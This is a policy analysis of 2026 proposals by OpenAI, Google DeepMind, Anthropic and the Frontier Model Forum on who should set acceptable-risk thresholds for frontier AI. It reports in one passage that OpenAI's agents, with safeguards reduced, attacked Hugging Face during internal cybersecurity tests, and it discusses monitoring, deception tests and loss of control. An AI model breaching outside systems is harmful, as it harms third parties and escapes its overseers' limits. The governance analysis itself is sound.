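The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published an analysis of the blueprint on 18 June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that reuses OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) went through each provision and asked what it would need to work.

Khan regards the CAISI evaluation as the core of the framework, but as closer to "advisory" than "mandatory" because CAISI cannot withhold permission for a release. In practice, it works like a well-funded government red team, a group that probes a model for weaknesses, whose results the company must disclose. The remaining pressures on the developer are publicity before the release and liability after any harm. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of what the framework covers but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

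The deadline makes the problem worse. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when overloaded, and companies would then receive permission automatically. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. At that level, the main difficulty would be paying scarce experts who can earn more in industry, rather than buying computing power. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension seems a modest change and would address much of OpenAI's worry about open-ended delay. Khan also sees legitimate value in OpenAI's design because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its product.

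The blueprint also leaves key terms undefined. The provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase "severe risk". Another undefined term is "critical safety incident", which Khan compares to "reportable incident" in a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, a term that still had no settled definition four years later. Congress could borrow the severity threshold in California's SB 53, since OpenAI wants to build on that law, but this would only define how large a harm has to be, not how likely.

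If companies shape how risk is measured, the real decision could shift back to them. There are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods for measuring self-improvement with help from frontier developers, which would also supply measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous", so a neutral law could end up enforcing an industry standard. Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry expertise, but proposes published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. Khan also writes that a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process.

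Khan's other major concern is timing, because Congress could displace state laws with one vote, while the tests, standards and qualified assessors would take years to build. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the comprehensive federal framework "in place". But a framework could be legally in place long before it worked, and OpenAI does not specify in the blueprint which it means. Khan also questions the plan to build a market of certified private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess that many directly, perhaps sooner and more independently.

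Any proposal this short would have gaps, and OpenAI says it is offering guiding principles rather than every detail of implementation. That is a fair answer to many of Khan's points about definitions and staffing, but not to the point about blocking, because OpenAI made a specific choice there.

### Safety bars and voluntary standards in September

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during internal cybersecurity evaluations, which exposed a gap in the blueprint. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to test their full abilities. Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate models before public release, and incident reports would cover "deployed models". Independent assessors would also periodically review internal deployments and monitoring, but they would have had no power to stop the cybersecurity evaluations.

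Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took a stronger position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. He also wanted companies to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing.

Lehane argues for public control because frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing risk. He calls this a "fragmented system of private governance" and wants to replace it with democratically accountable standards, independent verification and transparency. On this view, even a lab's careful choice of how much risk to tolerate is a private judgement. Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mismatch between who profits and who bears the risk. Lehane puts more weight on the concentration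 of power, which he argues good public rules should reduce.

Lehane then writes that governments should "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", which is the closest OpenAI's 2026 proposals come to requesting a government risk threshold. This goes beyond the blueprint by giving governments the job of setting the bar and by covering development as well as release. If developers cannot meet a safety bar without slowing the growth of capabilities, Lehane wants them to put safety first. But he doesn't say what a bar would measure, where it should be set, or which public body could make a company stop.

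Until such thresholds exist, OpenAI will apply its own. Lehane promises that the company will slow or stop work that poses "an unacceptable safety risk", in line with its safety framework. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. In both cases, OpenAI would decide when a problem was serious enough to act on.

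In the same essay, the phrase "with or without government support" refers only to voluntary standards. Lehane wants frontier labs to start agreeing on these immediately, beginning with how they monitor models for behaviour that violates human intent. He says the standards would complement federal law and democratic oversight, not replace them. This is a sensible step to take before Congress acts, particularly for monitoring, where the labs have most of the relevant knowledge.

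There is still a risk that the companies' standards would become the government's by default. OpenAI already hopes that states will converge on a common baseline for Congress to codify, and an industry standard could become law the same way. Khan had raised a related worry about the blueprint, which asks for legal certainty so that competitors can collaborate on safety. The companies could use that collaboration to coordinate their release norms and capability thresholds, which might reduce competition and make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

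OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, called for a US-led mechanism to connect national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting. Constantin (2026) reported the request in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, a few days before Altman briefed the UN Security Council. The second part of the blueprint added "pacing the frontier" to OpenAI's goals, through collective action by the labs and government intervention. OpenAI promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

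### Perplexity as a measure

By October the debate had turned to whether to limit how intelligent models become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described an emerging push for a cap among attendees of The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the unit for such a cap.

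Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual calculation takes the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, finds its logarithm, averages this over the whole text and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

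N is the number of tokens. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to this average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a cap on intelligence would be a perplexity that no developer could go below.

OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

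Pachocki wants to use the metric to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the metric is a good candidate for one of the measures used in such comparisons and standards, and thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores despite the benefit to competitors.

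Turning the metric into a rule would take more work. Other companies cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code, so someone would have to maintain a common set of texts that no developer had trained on. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so scores per token are hard to compare unless the rule corrects for the difference. And the proposed measure applies to the base model, so a developer could stay above the minimum perplexity and still make its systems much more dangerous through the later training and tools that turn the model into a capable agent.

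Even a perfect threshold based on perplexity would be a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold, because two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one company had tightly restricted its model and the other had given its model free access to the internet.

### The November memo

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, the same day Amodei published the second part of his proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The memo calls perplexity OpenAI's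 "closest approximation of model IQ".

Altman and Brockman base the first principle on the view, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Most arguments for thresholds assume instead that the danger comes from misuse or from AI that pursues the wrong goals. If Altman and Brockman are right, evidence that a model is aligned and protected against misuse would not be enough to justify building it. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

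The second principle resembles the if-then commitments in Anthropic's original scaling policy, applied to the whole industry. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a reasonable start because if monitoring fails, people have less chance of noticing other failures. But somebody would have to decide how reliable monitoring must be and find the perplexity score at which it falls short. Perplexity also ranks models against each other and doesn't measure how far a model has surpassed people, which is what the first principle would limit.

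Constantin points out that in their memo, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not propose a process or date for doing so. They address the call largely to other labs, arguing that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and mention that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

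In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the memo a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is accurate about the memo's present effect, since nothing in it would stop any company from training any model. But the criticism is too harsh on the underlying idea, because a limit that rises only when developers demonstrate better safeguards could be strict, depending on who judges the demonstration.

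In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested capping the yearly growth of AI capability. They had an enforcer in mind but no agreed way to measure that growth. By November 2026, OpenAI had a possible measure but no longer specified an enforcer.

### The jobs OpenAI would give government

OpenAI's most concrete request is for government to help evaluate models. CAISI would test them before release, set standards for outside assessors and report what it learned to policymakers. It could conclude that a model was too dangerous, but that conclusion would be advisory.

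On how much risk is acceptable, OpenAI has moved from general statements about democracy to Lehane's request for shared safety bars, but it has not proposed what those bars should be. It has not asked governments to ratify thresholds that companies propose, though the result would be close to ratification if the labs agreed on voluntary standards and Congress later wrote them into law.

OpenAI mostly wants government to enforce procedures. Government would penalise a developer that skipped a test or hid an incident, and courts could hold the developer liable after a disaster. The licensing agency and international inspectorate proposed in 2023 would have gone much further. In the blueprint, Lehane's essay and the November memo, OpenAI names no public body that could stop a company from releasing a model because the risk is too high.

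## What Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum have said

Neither Google DeepMind nor the Frontier Model Forum has asked governments to define an acceptable level of risk or to approve one that companies propose. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, has proposed a body that would test frontier models and could eventually keep them off the US market. The Forum has written that society should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, but it has not recommended that any public authority decide.

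### Google DeepMind's safety framework

Google DeepMind's current policy is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. Its capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier for abilities that could lead to "significant" but not "severe" harm. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A model in the lower tier needs only a simpler assessment. The distinction between "significant" and "severe" therefore affects how much evidence Google requires, but the framework doesn't define either word by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

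A model that reaches none of these levels automatically counts as acceptable. For the others, "the appropriate governance function" inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models already make possible. Safeguards are adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". This standard has the form of a risk threshold but doesn't give a number. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should make that kind of value judgement.

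The test applies mainly to releases. For automated research, it also covers high-risk uses inside Google. Further training requires only that Google considers its security against theft and tampering adequate, so Google could keep training a well-secured model no matter how dangerous its abilities became.

The newsletter writer frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but finds its external accountability limited and its governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and doesn't identify who makes the decision.

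Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts similar ones. It recommends the second-highest of RAND's five security levels for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly the same cost, and says the whole field must adopt that level. Google DeepMind addresses these recommendations only to the industry, whereas Anthropic uses the same collective-action argument to call for outside decision-makers.

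Under the framework, governments mostly receive information. If Google finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This information might include test results and plans for safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) stated the same aim when it announced version 2.0. Google decides whether the risk is serious enough to report, and the framework gives officials no part in deciding what happens next.

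### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's requests go beyond those in the framework. In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with them. He published a detailed proposal on 14 July, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, and is now its chair.

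Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the industry, that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI version would work in stages:

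- The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer lets people download it.
- Developers voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security.
- Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
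- If the situation becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The benchmark scores in the first stage serve the same purpose as a compute threshold. They should go out of date more slowly, since the body would update them regularly and a capable model trained with little compute would still qualify.

The third stage would need a standard for passing, which Hassabis doesn't give. To fail a model for helping with biological weapons, the body would have to decide how much help is too much. That would be a capability threshold, and choosing it sensibly would require a view of how much risk is acceptable. Hassabis's list of things to test for includes dangerous biological and cyber abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception, but also good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images. A missing watermark presumably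 shouldn't count as much as real help with a pathogen, but the essay gives no way to weigh them.

Hassabis also leaves unclear how much control the government would have over the standard. He writes only that the body could be "federally overseen", which could mean anything from approving each standard to reviewing an annual report. The SEC has to approve many of FINRA's rule changes before they take effect. If a federal agency had the same power over the AI body's pass mark, the arrangement would come close to ratification.

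Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have representatives, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a board would be well qualified to judge whether a test measures what it should, but would have no special claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. When Hassabis writes that some questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", he is referring to economics, values and the meaning of life after AGI (AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain), not to acceptable risk.

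Hassabis's case for acting quickly draws partly on events in June, when the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" and hoped the new body would be operating before the end of 2026. The episode showed that a government may block a model even if no one has written down what makes a model too dangerous. This is a good argument for having rules, and it is at least as strong an argument for a published limit as for a testing body.

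Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's, in which a federal agency could block a release from the first day. The two plans differ in timing, but their structures are more alike than this contrast suggests. In Anthropic's June framework, private evaluators would usually make the main judgement and an agency would act on it, while Hassabis would give that judgement to a private body overseen by an agency. Like OpenAI, Hassabis wants to build expertise before making anything compulsory, but he specifies what should follow, which OpenAI's blueprint does not. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory.

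### Support for Amodei and Burnham

When Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier in September, Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This was a meaningful endorsement from a competitor, but it did not commit Hassabis to any particular limit, including the two Amodei had suggested.

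On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement on AI. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach a deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The agreement would require that people can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose the risks they find, and that independent experts can test the most powerful models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). Burnham also wants to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from criminals, and has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to develop new international standards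 with the industry.

The principle that "humans must always retain control" sounds like a risk threshold that allows no chance of losing control. No developer could prove that it met such a threshold. The AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Applied literally, the principle could rule out the next generation of models. If governments intend a less strict rule, they will have to decide how much doubt about human control they can accept, and Burnham has not proposed a level.

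Hassabis's reply suggests he has the less strict version in mind. He wrote that human oversight and evolving safety standards were essential both to manage the risks and to realise AI's potential. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote him as looking forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". A balance implies accepting some risk for some benefit, and working with governments could mean anything from advising them to sharing the decision.

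Axios described the July essay as a personal manifesto, and the two endorsements were social media posts. None of them commits Google to a position on a bill.

### The Forum's preference for capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum published its main work on thresholds in 2025, when its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) compares compute, risk and capability thresholds, and describes a newer, outcome-based type, citing Meta. A company using this approach lists the outcomes it considers intolerable and the scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them. It then tests whether its model could make one of those scenarios possible when nothing else could. This combines something like a severity threshold with a test of the model's abilities.

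The Forum considers capability thresholds an "effective compromise". Compute thresholds are easy to measure, but developers have found ways to build risky systems with less computation, and some very large models have only harmless abilities. Risk thresholds relate most directly to harm, but the Forum considers the risk too hard to estimate for now, for much the same reasons as Koessler and colleagues, whom it cites. It accepts that capability thresholds may not account for how people will use a model after release, and it sees promise in risk thresholds if estimates become reliable.

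Unlike Koessler and colleagues, the Forum does not derive its capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, and without one nobody can explain why a threshold is set where it is. In its brief, the Forum also omits the researchers' conclusion that regulators should set that level, although it mentions that aviation regulators do so. Instead, it recommends a "multilateral discussion" among those involved in developing, deploying and regulating AI, without specifying who would make the final decision.

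### Acceptable risk in the June 2025 report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two decisions that companies often combine. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the company can release the model or train it further with safeguards in place. The company accepts or rejects a risk in the second decision. The Forum's examples are qualitative. For instance, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

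Governments already use severity thresholds for other dangers. The Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The Forum reports that AI developers have no standard figure of their own, and it doesn't recommend adopting the British one.

The Forum describes two baselines that companies could compare their models with. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, gives a stable standard but puts a careful company at a disadvantage if others are less careful. The alternative is to count only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available, which the Forum warns could cause "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1%, and each new model may raise it by up to 0.2 percentage points. After ten releases the chance could be 3%, even though no company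 had broken its rule.

Only a limit on the total would prevent this, and no single company can enforce one. That makes risk creep one of the best arguments for a government threshold. The Forum recognises that companies may be unable to keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards to allow comparison. This might stop a company from falling below the norm, but it would not show whether the norm was safe enough.

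At the end of the report, the Forum says that the question of what level of frontier AI risk is acceptable involves "democratic decision-making", and that settling it requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". The Forum thus concedes that developers should not have the final word, but it doesn't specify whether those structures should be legislatures, regulators or industry standards bodies. The executive summary mentions public discourse and stakeholder input but not governance structures, and it lists the question among areas in which the Forum's own members are "advancing work".

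### Why the Forum stops there

One explanation is that a technical organisation should not take policy positions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that the organisation "does not engage in lobbying". This is a choice, because the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, which the law allows to lobby. It is also consistent with the Forum's early plans, which offered to "support and feed into" government initiatives. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists seven publications from 2023 to 2025, all on technical subjects such as testing and the components of safety frameworks. A joint position would have been difficult anyway, because the Forum represents both Anthropic, which wants government to be able to block models, and OpenAI, whose blueprint withholds that power.

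The less charitable explanation is that the members want to keep setting their own thresholds. They support the Forum, and everything it recommends would let them do so. It proposes fixing inconsistent baselines through harmonisation "across industry", and the February brief mentions outside oversight only as something that "may be required". The no-lobbying rule doesn't fully explain this, because the Forum could have published a technical guide showing governments that wanted to set a limit how to turn a chosen probability of catastrophe into capability thresholds. That would have drawn on its members' expertise without endorsing a bill.

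The first explanation fits the evidence somewhat better. An organisation trying to protect its members' discretion would have had little reason to write that acceptable risk is a matter for democratic decision-making, and both documents came out a year or more before the strongest calls for regulation from the Forum's members. The missing guide still counts against the Forum, because both publications were meant to explain how to set thresholds. Whatever the Forum's motive, the companies will continue to decide how much risk is acceptable until someone else does.

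### Testing without a stated limit

Neither Google DeepMind, in its framework, nor the Frontier Model Forum has asked government to do any of the four jobs it could do. Hassabis, however, wants a federally overseen body to judge models and, once its tests are good enough, to enforce the results by controlling access to the US market. He has not asked government to define the level of risk behind those tests or to ratify a level that companies propose, although close federal oversight of the pass mark could amount to ratification.

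## Two opposite objections to the companies' calls

Critics of these calls disagree about what is wrong with them. Some expect the companies to get the rules they ask for, and think those rules would protect them from smaller competitors. Others expect the companies to get public credit for asking while binding rules arrive late, weak or not at all. Both groups focus mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI. They can't both be right about the same law, because a rule that never takes effect can't push anyone out of the market. But a company could fail to get a law and still gain from any voluntary arrangements that replaced it.

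### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

Sacks argues first that an audit or a risk report costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. VandeHei and Allen quote a post in which he calls these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He thinks the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*), so it would spend about 0.03%.

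Sacks also argues that rules written for the frontier would reach companies well behind it. Anthropic's compute threshold is 10^25 operations. The leading models take roughly 10^27, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As computation gets cheaper, more companies will exceed the threshold. When Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in October, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If he is right about both cost and coverage, the largest labs could lose money to the new rules but still gain an advantage over their competitors, who would lose proportionally more.

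Sacks goes further and says that this is Anthropic's strategy, but the evidence about intent is thin. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". The claim is second-hand at best, and Kahn reports that Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". The economic argument doesn't depend on intent, because rules can entrench a company even if its leaders sincerely want them for safety.

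### What the size exemptions answer

In August, Amodei replied to Sacks and Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

Anthropic's June framework answers most of the argument about cost because it applies only to developers that meet a financial test as well as the compute threshold. A startup that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would have no obligations under it until the startup was also earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is much weaker against a rule of this kind. But he was writing about the draft bill, and whether his objection holds there depends on how the bill defines a covered developer.

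Companies just above the threshold, particularly well-funded challengers, still have grounds to object. The financial test counts research spending as well as revenue, so it would cover a new company that had raised billions to compete with Anthropic but had no sales yet. In the example above, such a company would spend $20 million on compliance, at most 2% of its research spending of at least $1 billion. That is a real cost, but it is unlikely to decide who can compete. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already keep most startups out of frontier development.

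The exemptions also carry a safety risk. As VandeHei and Allen note in response to Sacks, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A broader exemption for small developers does more to meet Sacks's objection but less to reduce this danger. Anthropic has chosen to accept some of that risk, which counts at least somewhat against the view that it is using safety as a pretext to burden small companies.

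### Who writes the rules

Size exemptions do much less to answer the objection from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day after Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier. Gomez accepts that "AI needs guardrails", but he objects that a few dominant companies want to write the standards for everyone and have competition law relaxed while they do it, which he calls a cartel.

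Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings and gave three firms official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later, still only three firms had that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who could sell and service them.

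The ratings case is a fair warning about independent evaluators. Anthropic's framework would rely on private evaluators that an agency could rate, and a small group of approved firms could become just as hard to join. The lesson is that the government should publish its criteria and keep evaluators from depending on the companies they judge. If anything, the case supports a government limit on risk, since whatever a public body doesn't decide is left to the industry.

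Gomez has an interest here too. Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would be worth about $20 billion after merging with the German company Aleph Alpha. Cohere also came last in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of safety frameworks. This doesn't make him wrong about the ratings agencies. According to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), he opposes leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge, and people with no such interest agree with him. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

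The accusation that the companies are forming a cartel fits their plans to coordinate better than their requests for legislation. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Mills reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a joint standards body, which critics fear could exclude small companies and open-source developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even if a small company has no obligations under Anthropic's framework, its largest competitors could still agree among themselves on what counts as a safe model.

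The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites another precedent, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. The Board decided whether the market needed another airline, whereas the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe, and a manufacturer that meets the FAA's published standard has a strong claim to approval even if Boeing objects. Kahn argues more broadly that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

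An AI regulator could turn out like either agency. The companies' proposals include no written limit, which makes the worry about capture more serious than it needs to be, because officials have more room to favour companies they know well. Companies could still lobby for a published limit that suited them, but they would have to do it in public and before the decision.

### Credit for asking

The opposite objection is that the calls take the place of rules. A company that asks for regulation looks responsible, and it risks little if the request is vague or unlikely to become law. Meanwhile, it can help draft the bills legislators consider and offer voluntary measures that make a law seem less urgent. The public ends up with weaker or later rules than it would have had if the companies had kept quiet and legislators had listened to others.

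Most of this is plausible, but the last step is hard to establish. It requires guessing what legislators would have done otherwise, and American legislators might have done nothing.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) grants more than most critics do, writing that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he is saying. But Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company would drop them if they got in its way, and that they amount to trusting the industry to regulate itself.

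Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, outside experts to whom Anthropic promised access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and enforces this with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply to work there. Karpf expects the arrangement to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

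This is a convincing criticism of the voluntary arrangement, but a less fair description of what Amodei wants, since he has also asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The problem of pay would remain even under a legal mandate, unless the evaluators worked for the government, as bank supervisors do. Karpf also argues that much could happen without new legislation, citing Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and thinks the agency could enforce existing law on AI companies far more aggressively.

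OpenAI faced a similar reaction in April 2026, when it published the 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected responses from policy specialists. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that its ideas were enormous political projects that would not happen on their own, and that OpenAI should put its money and lobbying skill behind them if it was serious. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said that nine Senate forums had discussed the same topics in 2023 and 2024. Feliz had no objection to the ideas but saw a gap between naming solutions and building "real mechanisms to achieve them".

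These comments apply only partly to risk thresholds. The April paper was mostly about economics, with proposals such as public wealth funds and a shorter working week. Feliz's complaint applies less to the blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published two months later, but it fits the November memo well, since the memo names no enforcer.

Some of the critics in April also agreed with parts of OpenAI's paper. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, agreed that governments were behind and thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. But she called OpenAI the "most interested party" and did not want the conversation to end with the company that had started it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, liked the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, but objected that a political group with close ties to OpenAI's leaders was attacking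 a politician who had written a law with similar measures.

### Why one company can't do it alone

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asks companies that want a slowdown why they need the government's permission. Critics who think the calls replace rules could ask the same question.

The companies answer that a developer that stops alone cannot bind its competitors, a collective-action argument that Anthropic makes in its scaling policy. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This is a good reason to want legislation, and Sacks's question doesn't really address it, because companies that can slow down without permission still need some assurance that the others will too.

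The collective-action argument explains why a company won't stop alone, but it is a poor excuse for asking governments to stop everyone without specifying a numerical risk threshold. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish the yearly probability of catastrophe that it considers unacceptable without waiting for anyone else. The figure might embarrass the company or turn up in a lawsuit, but it would not give competitors a technical lead. Either company could also put a figure in the law it proposes, where it would bind every covered developer equally.

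Legislators' inaction since September is weak evidence for either side. VandeHei and Allen noted that the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing brought no new laws or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House. This is what we would expect if the companies prefer voluntary measures, but also what we would expect when the president was calling the risk to humanity a hoax and opposing new AI regulation. Terry (2026) wrote in December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

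### Stock listings, elections and sincerity

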